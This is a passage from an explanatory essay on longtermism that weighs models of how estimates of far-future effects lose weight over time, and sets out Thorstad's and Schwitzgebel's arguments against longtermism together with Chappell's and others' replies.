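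These probabilities are small for two reasons. First, a single grant is a tiny part of what humanity could spend, so it has little chance of preventing extinction, much as a single vote has little chance of deciding an election. This seems tolerable, because many donors together could make a substantial difference. Second, the case for longtermism may depend on assumptions that more donors can't make more likely, such as that simulated minds are possible or that civilisations are extremely stable. If the case needs those assumptions, and they are very improbable, everyone who acts on it will probably fail together.

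Philosophers have not agreed on a rule for ignoring small probabilities. Tarsney's proposal sometimes permits ignoring them, depending on how uncertain people are about everything their choice doesn't affect. Tarsney finds the choice between the two grants borderline under that rule.

### Measuring the noise

Tarsney's r is an assumption, and nobody can observe the rate at which civilisations end. In 2021 Duncan Webb proposed a model whose main input is easier to measure. In it, someone has an estimate of an action's benefit in each future year, and the estimates are noisier for later years. Before seeing any estimate, this person expects no effect on average, with variance σ². If the noise in the estimate for year t has variance f(t), then by Bayes' theorem the expected benefit is the estimate multiplied by σ² / (σ² + f(t)). An estimate with noise variance σ² is therefore halved, and one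 with noise variance 9σ² is reduced to a tenth.

David Bernard estimated numbers for this model in *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* (2023), a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. Bernard used eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy, that had followed participants for 5 to 20 years. For each trial, Bernard predicted the later results from the earlier ones, using a statistical relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes estimated from a separate set of people. Bernard then compared the predictions with the actual results, corrected them for a slight tendency to underestimate the benefits, and measured how the squared error grew with the length of the forecast.

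The variance of the noise rose slowly, by 0.0009 a year (in squared standard deviations of the outcomes), compared with a prior variance of 0.054. An estimate therefore loses half its weight after about 60 years. Bernard calculates that it keeps 10% of its weight after 561 years and 1% after 6,168.

This fading is much slower than Tarsney's e^(−rt). If an estimate predicts the same benefit every year for a million years, the weighted total equals about 580 years of the unweighted benefit, and about 90% of that total still comes after the first century. Rapidly growing benefits, like those in the space model, would easily outpace the decline in weight. But the result depends on how quickly noise grows. If it grows faster than in proportion to time, the weighted total for a constant annual benefit stays below a fixed limit however long the benefit lasts.

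The figures are also uncertain. The confidence interval for the yearly increase includes zero, and using its upper end moves the 10% point from 561 years to 158. That point moves to 68 years if the growth in noise accelerates and to 13,276 years if it slows. Twenty years of data are not enough to determine which curve is right. Rethink Priorities also assumes that prior uncertainty is the same at every time horizon. If it grew as fast as the noise, estimates would lose no weight. Predicting a deworming programme's effect on income is also a different task from predicting whether civilisation will survive. Bernard acknowledges that a model like Tarsney's may suit existential risk better, but says its inputs would be much harder to estimate.

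Evidence from other kinds of forecasting doesn't cover much longer periods. Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and reported in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he had learned little from them, partly because they were often too vague to score. Tarsney cites a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, has written that experts' accuracy in an earlier study fell towards chance within five years. Tarsney replies that it remained significantly above chance.

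The evidence is more hopeful for slow-moving political questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored judgements from 1988 and 1997 about what would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation. In a reply to commentators, the researchers say their study undercuts the generalisation that accuracy falls as people look further ahead. This slightly supports the longtermist case, since persistent states also change slowly. But the researchers chose questions on which change is rare, and it is easier to forecast that something will stay the same than to forecast what difference a grant will make to it.

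### How many decisions escape

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that some choices may have far-future effects large enough to outweigh everything else, but argues that most do not. The first reason is rapid diminution. Large long-term effects may be possible, but their probability can fall faster than their size grows. If an action's long-term effect follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it exceeds 50 lives is less than one in a million, and the chance of an astronomically large effect is negligible.

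Thorstad's evidence comes from economists and historians who look for lasting effects of past events. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, yet half a century later researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least damaged areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some studies report long-lasting effects, such as lower social trust in the parts of Africa that the slave trade hit hardest. Thorstad replies that such findings are few and often disputed, and that most of the events behind them also had enormous short-term effects.

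The bombing studies are good evidence that an area can recover from damage while the rest of the country survives. They are weaker evidence about effects on the whole world, because researchers compare one district with another and so cannot detect a change that affected every district equally. Thorstad notes that the atomic bombings ended a major war, a large effect of this kind.

The second reason is washing out. Thorstad uses the term more narrowly than Greaves and MacAskill do, to mean that good and bad possibilities cancel in expectation. Rome's destruction of Carthage shaped the modern world, but even now it is hard to say whether for better or worse. Thorstad argues that because there is so little evidence about the far future, people should stay close to a starting view on which benefits and harms are equally likely. The argument uses the same weighting formula as Webb's model. Thorstad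 adds that many professional forecasters refuse to make predictions over centuries, and that value is harder to predict than a single quantity because it depends on population, health, freedom and much else. This supports substantial cancelling, but exact cancelling would require matched possibilities, which Greaves found in simple cluelessness but not in complex cases.

The third reason is that people can only choose options they have thought of. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness on particular days would greatly improve the course of history. No donor could identify them, so that option doesn't help someone choosing between half a dozen charities.

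Thorstad concedes that the search for dangerous asteroids may escape all three problems. Since the 1990s, the Spaceguard programme has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Humanity's survival can last a long time, astronomers predict orbits well, and Congress knew the option existed. Thorstad accepts the longtermist's valuation of the programme only for the sake of argument, and warns that its benefits would be short-lived if other risks are high.

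Thorstad does not extend the concession to engineered pandemics or AI, where the evidence is thinner and efforts can backfire. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, put at least $30 million into the AI company OpenAI in the hope of making the industry safer. Many longtermists now doubt that OpenAI has been a strong advocate for safety, and Thorstad suggests that the money may have helped to build dangerous systems. This is a problem for longtermists, because the work with the best evidence is mostly finished and the case for AI safety rests on inputs that nobody has measured.

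## Schwitzgebel's three arguments and the replies, 2022 to 2026

Thorstad accepts that a few projects may have large and predictable effects on the far future. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, denies that any do once the future is far enough away. He criticised longtermism on his blog in January 2022 and expanded one of his objections that August in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2022). He kept the title for a full-length draft in December 2023 and for the version that the journal *Utilitas* accepted, dated July 2025.

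Schwitzgebel's thesis is that nobody can justifiably believe that any action now available will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. He concludes that effects that distant should carry no weight in our decisions, even to break a tie. He doesn't deny that people living then would matter, but argues in the online magazine *The Latecomer* that we should ignore them because we cannot know what would help them. He accepts concern for the next several hundred years, and thinks cautious guesses about the next thousand are worthwhile. He argues that the weight should fall to zero somewhere between a thousand and a billion years from now, but doesn't say where.

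This target is narrower than longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of future lives covers only a million years, and in some versions of Tarsney's space model nearly all the value arrives by then. In his final version, Schwitzgebel grants that MacAskill does not explicitly commit to a billion-year horizon in *What We Owe the Future*. Schwitzgebel's arguments count against most longtermists' views only if they also hold over much shorter periods.

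### An endless universe

When someone raises a hand, particles that bounce off it take new paths and disturb other particles, and the disturbance keeps spreading after the last stars burn out. Standard cosmology sets no end to time, so even extremely unlikely chance fluctuations should eventually occur, including new galaxies with inhabitants. Schwitzgebel, who developed this picture with the philosopher of physics Jacob Barandes, imagines one stray photon triggering an astronomer's instrument and making her career, and another giving a diplomat cancer, which leads to a war. Almost every action would have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones.

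Suppose someone can give a million dollars to an effective charity, with a near-term benefit of m, or use the money to burn down a neighbour's house, with a near-term benefit of n. Adding the infinite good and bad effects gives totals of m + ∞ − ∞ and n + ∞ − ∞. Both are undefined, so neither is larger. Being 99.9% sure that the physics is wrong doesn't help, because the gift is then worth 0.999m + 0.001(∞ − ∞), which is still undefined. Greaves's point about random walks also means that we can't assume the good and bad effects cancel.

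In his August 2022 post, Schwitzgebel treats this as a reductio ad absurdum of judging actions by all their consequences with no discount for time. The problem isn't specific to longtermism, since it removes the case for bednets as well as for asteroid detection. Anyone who wants to rank the gift above the arson by expected value therefore has to change this way of judging actions. For longtermism, the important question is whether that change would also allow effects a million or a billion years away to count.

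Tarsney and Wilkinson have proposed a repair called Sum of Value-Probability Differences. Roughly, the chooser works out, for each location in the universe, how much the choice changes the probability of each amount of value there, rather than totalling each action's entire future. A galaxy that appears by chance in the extremely distant future is no more likely to contain happy people after the gift than after the arson, so it contributes zero, and only predictable differences count. This resembles Greaves's treatment of the old lady, and it would preserve the case for longtermism, because preventing extinction makes a predictable difference for as long as humanity survives.

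Schwitzgebel doubts that it fully succeeds. Some locations might have infinite or undefined prospects, and subtracting one of those from another does not give zero. Some choices, such as sending light signals towards galactic north instead of south, might also change the prospects at infinitely many locations. One such possibility, however unlikely, is enough to make the sum unusable. These are fair doubts about whether anyone has a general solution, but they are a weaker reason to prefer nearer effects, because without a solution the standard calculation cannot rank the gift above the arson either.

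A longtermist could stop counting effects at the heat death of the universe, on the grounds that later effects are pure chance. Schwitzgebel calls this a reasonable response, but points out that it gives up the equal treatment of all times. And if ignorance justifies a cutoff there, it might justify an earlier one. An earlier cutoff would require us to be as ignorant about the effects of extinction a billion years from now as we are about galaxies that form by chance after heat death.

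### Dolphins and nuclear war

Schwitzgebel tries to show that we are, by telling stories in which disasters turn out well. The dolphin argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. One answer is that technological civilisations soon destroy themselves. If humanity will almost certainly destroy itself within 10,000 years, and wreck the planet too, it might be better for people to stop having children now and leave the Earth to dolphins and other species.

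In his example, a year of life on Earth is worth X with humans and other thriving species, X/100 with only the other species, and X/200 after humans destroy themselves in a catastrophe. Over a billion years, a peaceful exit now yields 10 million X, while another 10,000 years of humanity followed by catastrophe yields about 5 million X.

With these values, a 0.5% chance that humanity lasts a billion years would reverse the result. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply and answers that descendants of dolphins or bonobos might build a civilisation as good as ours, with less interest in technology and a better chance of lasting. The comparison then depends on whether humans or their successors are more likely to survive for a billion years, and he suspects that we flatter ourselves if we choose humans. A reader of his December 2023 blog post objected that only a technological species could settle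 100,000 planets. Schwitzgebel replied that this might work if most planets are lifeless, but that if one star system in a hundred has complex life, the settlers might destroy something more durable than themselves.

The nuclear argument starts from longtermists' belief that a nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone. Suppose a war has a 5% chance of causing extinction but otherwise frightens the survivors into reducing extinction risk from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving that period is then 14.0% with the war and 13.3% without it.

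The war immediately removes 5% of humanity's chance of survival, and each century of extra caution raises what is left by only about 0.1%, so the survivors would need to stay more careful for about 5,000 years to make up the loss. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell had already called an earlier version of the idea far-fetched in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a reply to the January 2022 post. Two years into the COVID-19 pandemic, governments were still not investing seriously in preventing the next one, and Chappell saw little reason to expect a rebuilt civilisation to learn from a tragedy in its distant past.

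Schwitzgebel wants the stories to be about as plausible as the longtermist's, so that readers suspend judgement about all of them. He does concede that if someone could obliterate the entire planet, doing so would probably make the billion-year future much worse. He isn't recommending extinction or war.

### Do rival stories make the odds even?

Suspending judgement is not enough to remove the far future from the calculation. Schwitzgebel admits that odds of 50.1% good against 49.9% bad could revive the case for longtermism. With a trillion lives to be gained or lost, that imbalance has an expected value of 2 billion lives. He suggests setting the odds at exactly 50% for every possible size of effect. Alternatively, people could assume that an action's expected value over a billion years equals its short-to-medium-term value unless they have good evidence otherwise, or conclude that mathematical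 decision theory fails here.

The claim that the odds balance exactly is hard to justify. Unlike the stories about the old lady and the dictator, the dolphin story has no matching counterpart. It depends on the Fermi paradox and the evolution of intelligence, whereas the case for human survival depends on what people might achieve. Someone can find two arguments about equally persuasive without reason to think the probabilities of their conclusions match to many decimal places. In a footnote to the draft, Schwitzgebel allows that his examples may involve complex cluelessness. His suggestion about short-to-medium-term value avoids the need for exact odds, but it assumes the conclusion the stories were supposed to support.

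A reader of the August 2022 post noted a possible asymmetry in favour of survival, since humanity could still choose extinction in 10,000 years if that seemed best, but couldn't undo extinction once it happened. Schwitzgebel answered that waiting has irreversible downsides too, because humans might meanwhile destroy the species that would have replaced them.

Schwitzgebel and Chappell nearly identified the source of their disagreement in the comments under *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*. Chappell thinks that saving and improving lives increases humanity's general ability to solve problems, which we should expect to be good in the long run unless there is a special reason to think otherwise. Schwitzgebel replied that greater abilities include greater powers of self-destruction, which is plausibly why the twenty-first century is more dangerous than the seventeenth. Chappell agreed that particular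 technologies bring new dangers, but thought this was a reason to assess each technology, not to doubt the value of global health. If Chappell is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the odds that saving lives helps rather than harms the long-run future are not exactly even.

Someone who finds every exact figure arbitrary might use a range of probabilities instead. Suppose the chance that an action is good for the far future is between 49% and 51%, with a trillion lives at stake. Its expected effect then ranges from a loss of 20 billion lives to a gain of 20 billion. Under one popular rule, we must reject an option only if some alternative is better under every probability in the range. Andreas Mogensen argued in "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021) that on this approach, someone who cares about everyone impartially may not be required to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the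 Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children.

This result is as much a problem for Schwitzgebel as for longtermists, because the uncertainty swamps the lives that bednets save now. In 2025 Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed a solution called bracketing, in which people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and choose based on the rest. That would support something like Schwitzgebel's policy. But there are many ways to divide an action's consequences, and the choice of division can change which action ranks best.

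### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The most important effects of an action may be ones nobody has imagined. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. This person probably wouldn't have thought of hastening the scientific revolution and might have supported spreading Christianity by force.

Anthony DiGiovanni bases a general argument on this kind of unawareness, and Chappell (2026) summarises and then criticises that argument in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*. DiGiovanni argues that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give the first a higher expected value. DiGiovanni thinks our understanding of the consequences is too coarse to provide such a reason for any pair of actions, and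 concludes that an impartial concern for consequences never justifies preferring one action to another.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that failing to think of a possibility is like lacking any other information, and does not affect which choice is best ex ante. They suggest adding a catch-all state to the calculation for everything the chooser hasn't considered, with its own probability and value. The value is hard to choose, because setting it to zero assumes that the unknown good and bad effects cancel, and any other number looks arbitrary. Their reply might show that the medieval altruist was not irrational, but it does not change the outcome, since the altruist's money would still have gone to a religious war.

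Chappell is more willing to rely on judgement. He distinguishes hard questions, which further investigation might settle, from questions on which nobody could realistically form a reasonable view. He thinks DiGiovanni has shown only that questions about the far future are hard. Chappell is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true. He also proposes a principle, Value Correlation, that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects. One critic asked why anyone should trust Chappell over an "Anti-Richard" with the opposite hunches. Chappell answered that one could ask the same question about any philosophical belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past.

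That answer is a good defence against the claim that all judgements about the far future are worthless. It gives longtermists little help, though, because they need to know which good actions have the best long-run effects. If visible benefits were the only guide, they would have no distinctive advice to give.

The dispute is still open. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that an Effective Altruism Forum competition for critiques of cluelessness drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first place with an attack on the unawareness argument, but the judges did not award a further prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry. Two of the three judges, Mogensen and DiGiovanni, had written leading arguments for cluelessness.

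### A chain that must not break

Schwitzgebel argues that even if we could tell which actions help, their expected effect after a billion years would still be negligible. For a donation today to cause a trillion extra happy lives a billion years from now, an unbroken chain of events must link the donation to those lives. Each event must happen because of the donation, and the lives must depend on that event. The chain breaks if something undoes the donation's effect, or if the same result would have come about anyway.

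If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking every century, the chance that it lasts a billion years is one in 2 to the power of 10 million. Schwitzgebel then assumes, much more generously, that humanity survives the next 10,000 years, nearly eliminates existential risk and locks in good values, so that the chain has only a 1% chance of breaking every million years. Its chance of lasting a billion years is then 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. He gives humanity only a 1% chance of reaching that stable condition, which lowers the figure to about one in 2.3 million.

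He doubts that AI could make good values last that long. A world government too rigid to change might fail to deal with unforeseen dangers. And if later generations are as creative and intelligent as longtermists hope, it seems unlikely that anyone could bind them permanently to our values. These objections apply better to a good lock-in than to a bad one. The regime that Finnveden and colleagues describe could accept stagnation and use AI to suppress dissent, and it would not need creative citizens. Preventing such a regime could therefore have lasting effects even if nobody can lock in good values.

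A chance of one in 2.3 million is also not negligible by itself. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100,000 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion. Multiplying that by one in 2.3 million gives a chance of about 4 in 10¹⁶, far below the one in a trillion that Schwitzgebel considers too optimistic. The donation would be worth 0.0004 lives if an unbroken chain led to a trillion lives, and about 430 million lives if it led to 10²⁴.

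Schwitzgebel answers that we should become much more sceptical as the promised benefit grows. In one of his examples, an action has a one-in-a-trillion chance of adding a trillion lives, a one-in-ten-trillion chance of adding ten trillion, and so on. Each step adds one expected life, so the total is 39 if the series stops at 10⁵⁰ lives. In another example, the action has a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance of adding a trillion lives, and each tenfold increase in the benefit makes it twenty times less likely. The total then stays below 0.0002 expected lives, however far the series continues. He compares longtermism to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money in return for an enormous reward that he almost certainly can't deliver.

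Schwitzgebel also treats the break rate as known in his estimate of 0.004%. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the rate is 1% per million years and gives a 1% chance to a rate a hundred times lower. At the lower rate, the chain has about a 90% chance of lasting a billion years. The overall chance is therefore about 0.9%, more than 200 times Schwitzgebel's figure. Tarsney found the same effect when averaging over rates of nullifying events. Schwitzgebel allows for uncertainty about whether humanity will reach a stable condition, but uses a single rate after that.

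In January 2022 Chappell argued that any non-trivial chance of long-term survival was enough for the longtermist's calculation, and suggested that humanity might achieve it by spreading among the stars or by giving a friendly AI the power to prevent disasters. Schwitzgebel replied that a credence of about 1% might be reasonable and that the stakes could still be enormous after dividing by 100, though he later added that he might withdraw this concession. In a more recent discussion of rapid diminution, Chappell wrote that even 99% confidence in a model with low stakes wouldn't make the overall expected value low. He has also said that Schwitzgebel and Thorstad don't take enough account of uncertainty about which model is right.

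This is the most serious objection to the negligibility argument, but it works only if the low rate is a credible possibility. If the person in the example gave the low rate a one-in-a-billion chance, it would add almost nothing to the 0.004%. Chappell himself dismisses Pascal's mugger by giving the promised reward a negligible probability. He finds a long and safe future much more credible than the mugger's promise, and admits that he has little more to say to someone who does not.

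### If only the next thousand years count

Schwitzgebel adds that thinking about the billion-year future takes effort, invites overconfidence, and might encourage authoritarian fantasies or neglect of people who are suffering now. If the expected benefit is a quadrillionth of a life, he writes, it may not be worth a millisecond of thought. These drawbacks matter only if the benefit really is that small. In 2022, Chappell responded to a similar worry by saying that the people he knew who cared most about the far future also seemed to do the most for the global poor and for farmed animals.

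Schwitzgebel thinks longtermists can keep their practical advice and drop the billion-year reasoning, because the actions they recommend are plausibly good over a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill's figures allow a rough test of this. At ten billion lives per century, the next thousand years contain 10¹¹ lives. AI safety then saves about 0.1 lives per $100, four times as many as bednets. Pandemic preparedness saves only 0.00002 and asteroid detection 0.00000003, although these figures leave out disasters that kill many people without causing extinction. All three may still be worth doing, but only AI safety would be a better use of the next $100 than bednets.
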